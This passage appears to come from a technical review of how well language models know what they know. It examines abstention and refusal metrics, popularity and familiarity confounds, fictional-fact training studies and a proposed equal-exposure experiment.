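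The remedy is to run the questions twice, once with abstention allowed and once without. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models this way in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* They kept each model's answers from the first run and forced answers only to the questions it had refused. They counted a refusal as justified if the forced answer was wrong and needless if it was right.

The basic comparison is between a model's abstention rate on questions it would have answered wrongly and its rate on questions it would have answered correctly. The formula used earlier for refusal training turns these two rates into an AUROC, and it also applies to models trained to say "I don't know".

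Forced answers are an imperfect test of whether an abstention was justified. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random will be right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess makes a sensible abstention look needless. Some models also keep refusing when told to answer. Pan and colleagues counted these second refusals as wrong answers, which automatically makes the first refusal look justified, although they report that most models rarely refused twice.

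The AUROC of a yes-or-no decision also depends on how readily the model abstains. A model that almost never abstains can't score well, even if it can predict its own errors. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o skipped 1% of the questions and got 60.8% wrong. Even if all its answers to the skipped questions would have been wrong, the AUROC of its abstentions would be only 0.508.

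Pan and colleagues designed their Refusal Index to avoid this. They assume that each question has a hidden tendency to be refused and a hidden tendency to be answered wrongly, that both follow bell curves, and that a refusal or an error occurs when the relevant tendency passes a cut-off. They find the correlation ρ between the two tendencies that best reproduces the observed counts, then convert it to a rank correlation:

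$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

A more cautious prompt moves the cut-off for refusal but should not change ρ. Across four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution, the index varied by about 9% of its mean, averaged over five models, compared with 22% for SimpleQA's F-score. The index therefore controls reasonably well for a model's willingness to answer, but it does not control for entity popularity.

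### More abstention on obscure subjects, no self-knowledge

The two-tier model would answer 80 of 100 popular questions and 20 of 100 obscure ones correctly. Suppose it abstains on 10% of the popular questions and 70% of the obscure ones, choosing at random within each tier.

| Tier | Forced answer | Questions | Abstentions | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Right | 80 | 8 | 10% |
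| Popular | Wrong | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Obscure | Right | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Obscure | Wrong | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Both | Right | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| Both | Wrong | 100 | 58 | 58% |

Within each popularity tier, the model abstains equally often on questions it would get wrong and questions it would get right, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the tiers are pooled, it abstains on 58% of the questions it would get wrong and 22% of those it would get right, for an AUROC of 0.68. Its pooled accuracy is 50% on all questions and 65% on those it attempts.

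This model, which skips questions at random within each tier, has a Refusal Index of about 0.54. It would tie with the best of the five models for which Pan and colleagues report values, which range from 0.36 to 0.54 on PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia pages.

Abstention rates by tier can't show whether a model has self-knowledge within a tier unless the model is also forced to answer the questions it abstained on. Suppose a second model has the same abstention rates as the first, abstaining on 10 popular and 70 obscure questions. When forced to answer them, it gets 5 of the 10 popular questions and 10 of the 70 obscure ones right. Its AUROC is 0.59 in the popular tier and 0.63 in the obscure tier, so it has some self-knowledge that its abstention rates alone don't show.

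*MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that can pass tasks to one another. The system delegated 10.5% of easy tasks, 25.5% of medium ones and 41.5% of hard ones, which the paper presents as evidence that the system recognises difficulty. That is a fair description, but the agents could produce the same rates without any information about which individual tasks they would fail.

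### Abstention that follows confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use their confidence when they decide whether to abstain. The researchers first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four options, and recorded the probability of its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

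This probability predicted abstention much better than any other predictor tested. Alone, it had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how well a model fits yes-or-no data) of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for question difficulty, 0.017 for a numerical summary of the question's wording and topic, and 0.005 for how closely the question matched text retrieved from outside sources. Difficulty was GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled, which is a stricter control than popularity.

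However, the result concerns what drives abstention, and confidence could itself vary with familiarity. GPT-4o also wasn't very accurate at choosing when to abstain. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Assuming its answers stayed the same between runs, it abstained on 63% of the questions it got wrong when it had to answer and 53% of those it got right, which gives an AUROC of only 0.55.

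GPT-4o's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on another 1,000 SimpleQA questions, so its abstentions probably failed to use most of the information in those probabilities. Some of the gap between the two could come from unstable answers, since its preferred option changed on 18% of the questions. Still, poor abstention is weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge, because the model may have a good signal but use it badly.

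Kumaran and colleagues added a vector to Gemma 3 27B's activations that represented the difference between high and low confidence. Steering from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on attempted questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Confidence evidently has a causal effect on abstention in this model, and the model's willingness to answer can change greatly with little change in the accuracy of its answers.

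### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested abstention as a choice with consequences. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's number of correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. The idea comes from experiments in which animals can opt out of difficult trials. The game avoids asking models to describe their own certainty, which they could do by imitating human text.

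Before the game, the prompt shows 50 earlier questions from the same set. It includes the model's own answers, unmarked, and marks the teammate's answers right or wrong without showing them. The model can therefore estimate the teammate's accuracy, but it has to judge its own chances question by question. A separate baseline test supplies the answers the model would have given.

Ackerman ran the game with 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released between February 2024 and August 2025. There were four question sets:

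| Question set | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 447 difficult science questions | Multiple choice |
| GPSA | The science questions | Short answer |
| SimpleQA | 500 factual questions | Short answer |
| SimpleMC | Factual questions from SimpleQA | Multiple choice |

Average baseline accuracy was 48% on multiple choice and 23% on short answers. Ackerman dropped the short-answer questions that a model declined to answer in the baseline test. This was unavoidable without forcing models to answer, but it may have removed the questions on which models were most aware of their ignorance.

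To separate self-knowledge from visible signs of difficulty, Ackerman computed the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, controlling for question length and the share of non-letter characters. The controls also included topic and answer type for the factual questions, and domain and human-rated difficulty for the science questions.

Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman added another control by asking the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. The model had seven ranges to choose from, and Ackerman averaged them, weighted by the probability it gave each one. This control wasn't possible for some of the largest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

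### Weak signals and strong cues

Many models showed a statistically significant partial correlation on at least one question set, but few did on all four, and the highest value was 0.3. If a model would get half the questions right and delegated half of all questions, a correlation of 0.3 would mean it delegated 65% of the questions it would have gotten wrong and 35% of those it would have gotten right, for an AUROC of 0.65. Newer models generally did better. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions.

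A model's willingness to delegate also affects these correlations. If a model gets half the questions wrong but delegates only 10%, the correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if it would have missed every question it delegated. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering rather than delegating. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which Ackerman thinks may explain its poor result. The reported maximum of 0.3 could therefore understate how well some models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

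Ackerman also replaced correctness with the entropy of the baseline answer, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the options. For the multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy is better than correctness for testing whether models act on their uncertainty, because a model can do so consistently even when its uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. For the same reason, the correlation does not measure how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The top token probability predicted baseline correctness with an AUROC of only between 0.5 and 0.75.

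The visible signs of difficulty, combined with the model's estimate of public knowledge, often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more on the kinds of questions they tended to get right. For instance, several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, even though they did better than average on such questions.

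The comparison somewhat favours the cues, because it compares a group of predictors with a single one. With 15 predictors and 500 questions, noise alone would produce a multiple correlation of about 0.17 unless the analysis corrected for it. But the misuse of cues is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that many models' decisions depended on how hard a question would be expected to be.

In a simpler version of the Delegate Game without a teammate, models could pass or answer, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Their decisions followed the estimate of public knowledge more closely than in the full game. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings also usually followed difficulty cues more closely than their delegation decisions did.

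The answer and the option to delegate are both candidates for the model's next token, so a model could choose to answer just because one answer is highly probable, without making any judgment about it. Ackerman tested some of the more successful models on a version in which they first had to say only whether they would answer or delegate. The correlations with entropy became smaller but generally remained.

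Few models gained anything from delegating. If a model delegates well, its team should score higher than either member alone, because each can answer questions the other would get wrong. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their baseline answers, so baseline correctness is a noisy measure of whether a decision to answer or delegate was right.

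### Public knowledge is not popularity

The estimate of how many educated people would know an answer is the closest thing in Ackerman's study to a popularity control. Questions about famous subjects should tend to get higher estimates, but few people may know the answer to a particular question about a famous subject. The question about Carrie Underwood's *Cry Pretty* would get a very low estimate, as would a question about an unknown politician. A model could still treat the two questions differently because only Underwood's name is familiar.

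The estimate may also vary too little to be a useful control. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, which removed many easy questions. If nearly all the remaining questions fall into the lowest ranges of the estimate, controlling for it changes little, and differences in fame remain.

Controlling for the estimate risks over-control, as controlling for a model's familiarity ratings does, since a model may give a low estimate because it can't recall the answer itself. Ackerman's correlations could therefore be too high because popularity is uncontrolled, or too low because controlling for the estimate also controls for the model's own uncertainty.

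Adding page views would help and should be practical for the factual questions. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so most of them could probably be linked to a page, though someone would have to check that each page was about the question's subject.

### The missing breakdown by popularity

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published abstention rates by popularity tier together with the correctness of forced answers, though several include most of what this would require. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduced PreciseWikiQA, draws its questions from ten groups of Wikipedia pages, sorted by how central each page is in the network of links. Pan and colleagues forced answers to 2,000 questions made this way, but report a single Refusal Index per model for the whole set.

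Moon comes closest to testing abstention with popularity controlled. The study includes 500 PopQA questions, 50 from each tenth of the popularity range, and records both a forced answer and a decision on whether to abstain for each one. It doesn't break abstentions down by popularity, but one comparison does use popularity. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt, then compared its choices with those of a simple rule based on the dataset, the kind of fact and the popularity group, with both answering the same number of questions. The trained model scored 0.027 higher, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 point.

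This is probably not evidence of a signal beyond popularity. Moon describes fitting the simple rule to the training questions, which all came from TriviaQA and have no PopQA popularity group. If the rule was fitted that way, it could not have learned how popularity affects accuracy.

In the other comparisons, the trained model did no better than a rule based on how often other models answered each question correctly, or than a copy of itself trained on another model's labels. Moon concludes that the trained model had learned which questions are generally hard. In a single training run with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the model's own labels worked slightly better than another model's, by 0.020.

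Moon has released the outputs, so the missing table would need no new experiments, but it would be imprecise for any one popularity group. Suppose that the final version of OLMo 3 abstains on 70% of PopQA questions, as it did on the full set of 1,000, and would get a fifth of the PopQA questions right if it answered them all. With 10 right and 40 wrong answers in a group, the difference between the abstention rates for right and wrong answers has a standard error of about 16 points. Averaging the difference over all ten groups reduces the standard error to about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points, or an AUROC of 0.55. For the models that abstained on only about 5% of questions, most groups would contain two or three abstentions.

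## Teaching models facts with controlled exposure

Page views, text counts and familiarity ratings only estimate how often a subject appears in a model's training data. Researchers who invent the subjects and write the training passages know the exact number of mentions. They can also choose at random which facts to teach, so the taught facts don't differ systematically from the others in fame, topic or difficulty. With real people, the facts a model has learned usually do differ from the others in these ways.

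### Training a model to predict its own correctness

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trained models to judge whether they know an answer, then tested one of them on invented facts. During training, the model answered each TriviaQA question and separately said whether it knew the answer. Its score depended on both replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
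| Right answer | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong answer | 0 points | 1 point |

Right answers earn a separate point because, in one run that rewarded only accurate self-reports, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know". In each of 750 rounds, the researchers made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on 256 questions, and moved the weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

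For Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ (the measure of yes-or-no discrimination described earlier) rose from 0.20 to 0.93 on TriviaQA, while accuracy stayed near 42%. Without further training, d′ also rose on other question sets, for example from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA. But a learned heuristic of saying yes to familiar names could carry over in the same way to any set that mixes famous and obscure subjects.

The training also affected abstention. The researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Training had never included this instruction. They measured how often the model's choice to answer or abstain agreed with correctness. Agreement rose from 52% to 65% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 60% to 78% for the 3-billion one and from 60% to 67% for the 7-billion one. But unlike d′, agreement also depends on how readily a model abstains.

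### The fictional-facts test

To exclude familiarity, the researchers used a dataset that Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built from 100 invented events. GPT-4o wrote documents about each event, along with questions and answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the question–answer pairs, going through them ten times, and then gave it the self-knowledge training on TriviaQA. These are its results on the fictional questions:

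| Stage | Accuracy | d′ | Agreement between self-report and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% |
| After learning half the questions | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% |
| After self-knowledge training | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% |

The model had never practised judging its knowledge of these events. The paper concludes that the training connected the model's self-reports to its new knowledge, independently of familiarity.

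The agreement figure in the last row casts doubt on this. With an accuracy of 51.09%, a model that said no to every question would have an agreement of 48.91%, almost exactly the published figure. If *a* is accuracy, and *H* and *F* are again the shares of right and wrong answers for which the model says yes, then

$$\text{agreement} = aH + (1-a)(1-F)$$

The published numbers and a d′ of 0.65 imply that *H* is about 0.13% and *F* about 0.01%. A model with the same d′ that answered yes half the time would have about 63% agreement.

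FictionalQA had 7,500 questions before its developers filtered it. Even if the test used all of them, the model would have said yes to about five questions it got right and fewer than one it got wrong. The second number can be a fraction because researchers often replace a rate of zero with a small positive number to keep d′ finite. Treated as a yes-or-no confidence score, these replies have an AUROC of 0.501.

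Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the rise from 0.20 to 0.65 therefore depends on a few replies. The model might still have given "yes" a slightly higher probability when it knew the answer, even if it almost never replied "yes". The paper reports an AUROC based on that probability for TriviaQA, and the same calculation for the fictional questions would be much more informative than d′.

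### Recognising a question seen in training

Even a d′ of 0.65 based on thousands of yes answers would not rule out familiarity. Inventing the events removes any familiarity from the model's original training, but teaching half of the questions makes that half familiar, because the model has seen each of them ten times and has never seen the others. The prompt that asks whether the model knows the answer repeats the question, so the model could answer yes because it recognises the wording.

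The paper doesn't give accuracy separately for the two halves, but an overall accuracy of 51% is what we would expect if the model got nearly all the taught questions right and nearly all the others wrong. If it got 99% of the taught questions and 3% of the others right, saying yes to every question it had seen would give a d′ of about 4.2, without any check for the particular fact.

Familiar names may also help distinguish taught questions from untaught ones, depending on how the researchers divided the questions, which the paper doesn't explain. Each event has up to 75 questions, many about the same people and places. If the researchers divided the questions at random, about half of each event's questions would be taught. Nearly every event would appear in both halves, so familiar names would help little.

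But a random division would let some answers leak. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, one question asks where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place, and another asks where a sound-absorbing moat was first used. Both questions are about the same event and have the same answer, Lake Ypsilon, so a model taught only one of them might guess the answer to the other.

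If the researchers instead assigned each event entirely to one half, most names in the untaught half would be new to the model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared documents about two separate groups of events and found that the two sets shared only about 2% to 7% of their named entities. Familiarity with names could then predict success, as it does for questions about real people.

Invented facts can also be easier to guess than they seem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of a set of invented events, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points for those events and by 12.9 points for the rest, so most of the gain didn't come from learning particular facts. Some wrong options were implausible, and answers to open questions would probably be harder to guess. Still, researchers need to measure accuracy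 on facts they didn't teach rather than assume it is zero.

### Misleading associations of known strength

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* kept exposure equal and varied how strongly a person's surname predicted facts about them. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer city. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 of these people, with 50 passages about each.

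Each surname had a linked value for an attribute, such as a birth city. A person received the value linked to their surname with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. The surname gives no information about the birth city at ρ = 0 but strongly predicts it at ρ = 0.9.

The test asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of 2,000 new people, created by changing those people's middle names. Five detection methods then tried to separate correct answers about the known people from answers about the new ones:

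- perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own words a high probability
- entropy of the model's output probabilities
- entropy within a short window of the text
- a score based on attention
- a linear probe

The AUROC of these methods fell as ρ increased, and most methods performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented people to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text. In another experiment, they linked the wording of a question to its answer instead of surnames to attributes. Perplexity's AUROC was near 1.0 without the link and dropped steeply as the link grew stronger.

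The researchers added training examples in which the correct response to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know", but this didn't solve the problem. As ρ increased, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

Every known person had the same exposure, so differences in fame can't explain these results. A strong association can evidently make a model confident about someone it has never read about. The associated errors described earlier for real people may arise similarly.

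But high confidence isn't necessarily a mistake here. With *K* possible cities, a guess based on the surname matches the birthplace of someone drawn from the same population with probability

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With 100 cities, this is 1% at ρ = 0 and about 90% at ρ = 0.9. The researchers counted every answer about a new person as a hallucination, because no training passage supported it. But at ρ = 0.9, a model that gave such an answer 90% confidence would be well calibrated for people drawn from the same population. The falling AUROC therefore shows that recalled answers become harder to tell from inferred ones, which isn't quite the same as right answers becoming harder to tell from wrong ones.

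The paper's mathematical argument has the same limitation. It concerns kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar points. In one region, 99% of the points have the expected label, and in another the labels are random. Under certain technical assumptions, a learner that generalises well becomes confident about new points in the predictable region. The paper counts this as a failure of detection because the learner was not trained on those points, but the learner's predictions for them would be correct about 99% of the time.

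A fairer test of self-knowledge would use known people who weren't born in the city their surname suggests. If the model recalls the actual city for one person and gives the city the surname suggests for another, only the first answer is right, even though the model has had equal exposure to both people.

The comparison between known and new people doesn't hold familiarity constant either. Each new person's first name and surname appear in the training data, but their full name doesn't. A detector could therefore succeed at ρ = 0 by distinguishing familiar full names from unfamiliar ones, without measuring whether the model has stored a birthplace.

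### Associations in deployed models

The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using SimpleQA. They couldn't set the strength of an association in these models, so they estimated it from Wikipedia. They took each model's most common answer in ten attempts and calculated the overlap between articles that mention the entities in the question and articles that mention those in the answer:

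$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention at least one}}$$

They divided the questions into five groups by this overlap. Stated confidence and agreement among the ten answers both rose with overlap. This alone doesn't show that association causes overconfidence. Ni and colleagues found that right answers also tend to appear in more articles with the subject, so the groups with high overlap may contain more right answers.

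The detection results are better evidence. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the researchers measured how well the detection methods separated right from wrong answers within each group. This is a within-tier comparison, with tiers defined by strength of association instead of popularity. Detection worsened steadily as overlap increased, and most methods were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

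In the earlier example of Sarita Adve, the phrase "computer scientist" overlapped more with the wrong answer, the Association for Computing Machinery (0.0785), than with the right answer (0.0099). Adve's name also overlapped slightly more with the wrong answer (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002). Controlling for Adve's popularity would not have revealed either association.

### Exposure counts and confidence in OLMo 2

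Researchers can't set how often a model sees real facts during training, but they can count it when the training text is public. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the training text of OLMo 2 for exact matches of entity names. They compared frequently mentioned entities with entities that appeared exactly once, using four-option questions written from passages in that text. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for prompts without examples.

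| Measure | 7B, frequent | 7B, once | 32B, frequent | 32B, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5 | 53.6 | 92.2 | 68.2 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 92.7 | 74.0 | 97.0 | 82.5 |
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 72.8 | 42.1 | 60.2 | 48.1 |
| Accuracy when judging its own answers | 25.4 | 43.2 | 92.3 | 67.0 |
| Linear probe for correctness | 82.3 | 84.3 | 72.3 | 84.3 |

Agreement and answer probability are higher for frequent entities, so confidence rises with exposure. But these averages don't show whether, among equally frequent entities, confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

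The larger model seems much better at judging its own answers about frequent entities than about rare ones, but this may only reflect its higher accuracy on frequent entities. If it had called every answer correct, it would have scored 92.2% for frequent entities and 68.2% for rare ones, almost the same as its actual scores. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

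The probe's results for rare entities are more relevant. Each name appears once in the training text, and the question comes from the passage containing it, so exposure to both the name and the fact is nearly constant. The probe still scored 84% on both models, which suggests that their activations contain information about correctness that exposure doesn't explain.

That information may not be self-knowledge. Some questions are easier to guess from the options, and a probe could learn to recognise them. An outside predictor trained on the same questions would show how much of the score this explains. Exact matching also misses other spellings and paraphrases, so when it finds a name only once, the model may have seen other mentions.

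Ye and colleagues also compared how well models judged their own answers about facts from the training text and about later events. The larger model judged its answers correctly 83.8% of the time on academic questions from its training text, but only 54.8% of the time on questions about later news. It would have scored 56.4% on the news questions by calling every answer wrong. These questions were unusually hard, because the researchers had removed any that an OLMo 2 model answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts.

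### An equal-exposure experiment

A stricter experiment would mention every entity equally often but teach the queried fact for only half of them. Researchers could invent 1,000 people and ask about each one's birthplace, university, employer and occupation. They would teach the model two of these facts about each person, chosen at random.

Each person would appear in 40 passages, ten on each of the four topics. For a taught fact, all ten passages would state the answer in different words. For an untaught fact, the passages would discuss the topic without giving the answer, for example by describing a visit to the person's home town without naming it. Each kind of fact would be taught for about half the people, so it wouldn't predict whether the model had learned the answer. The answers would be unrelated to the names, to avoid misleading associations such as those between surnames and cities.

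The test questions would use wording that never appeared in training, and the model would learn the question format from examples about a separate group of people. The table shows which cues could distinguish taught from untaught facts in this design and in the two possible versions of the fictional-facts test.

| Cue | Fictional test, divided by event | Fictional test, divided by question | Equal exposure |
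|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Familiar question wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name seen with the topic | Yes | Partly | No |
| Stored answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If confidence depended only on familiarity with the name, topic or wording, its AUROC for distinguishing taught from untaught facts would be 0.5. A higher score would be evidence that the model detects the stored fact. Researchers should record confidence both before and after the model answers, because a signal that appears only afterwards could come from the model checking its answer.

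If passages avoid giving an answer, the model might learn that certain topics come without answers and use that as a cue. Researchers could instead give a different answer in each of the ten passages, although the model might then detect the contradictions. They could also repeat the taught facts few enough times that the model forgets some of them, then compare the remembered facts with the forgotten ones, since the passages about both state the answer equally often.

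The design could also measure the familiarity heuristic directly. Researchers could add 120 passages on unrelated topics for half of the people, without changing how often any fact appears. If the model became more confident about untaught facts concerning those people, the extra familiarity would be the cause. If it became more confident about those untaught facts than about taught facts concerning the less familiar people, familiarity would be outweighing its knowledge of the facts.

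The design has 4,000 questions, nearly five times as many as it would take to detect an AUROC of 0.55 if the answers were independent. This leaves room to resample by person rather than by question.

To teach a model fictional facts, Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed about 5% fictional text with 95% ordinary web text, because when half or more of the text was fictional, the model memorised the wording without learning to use the facts. The model also learned more from varied documents than from structured lists of the same facts. Any self-knowledge training that follows has to preserve what the model has learned. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, two reinforcement-learning methods reduced accuracy on the fictional questions to nearly zero, which left almost no new knowledge for the model to judge.

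No published study seems to have run this experiment. The synthetic people in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* would be a good starting point because they all appear equally often. Researchers could set ρ to zero, choose three of each person's six attributes at random, and replace the passages that state them with passages that only mention the topic.
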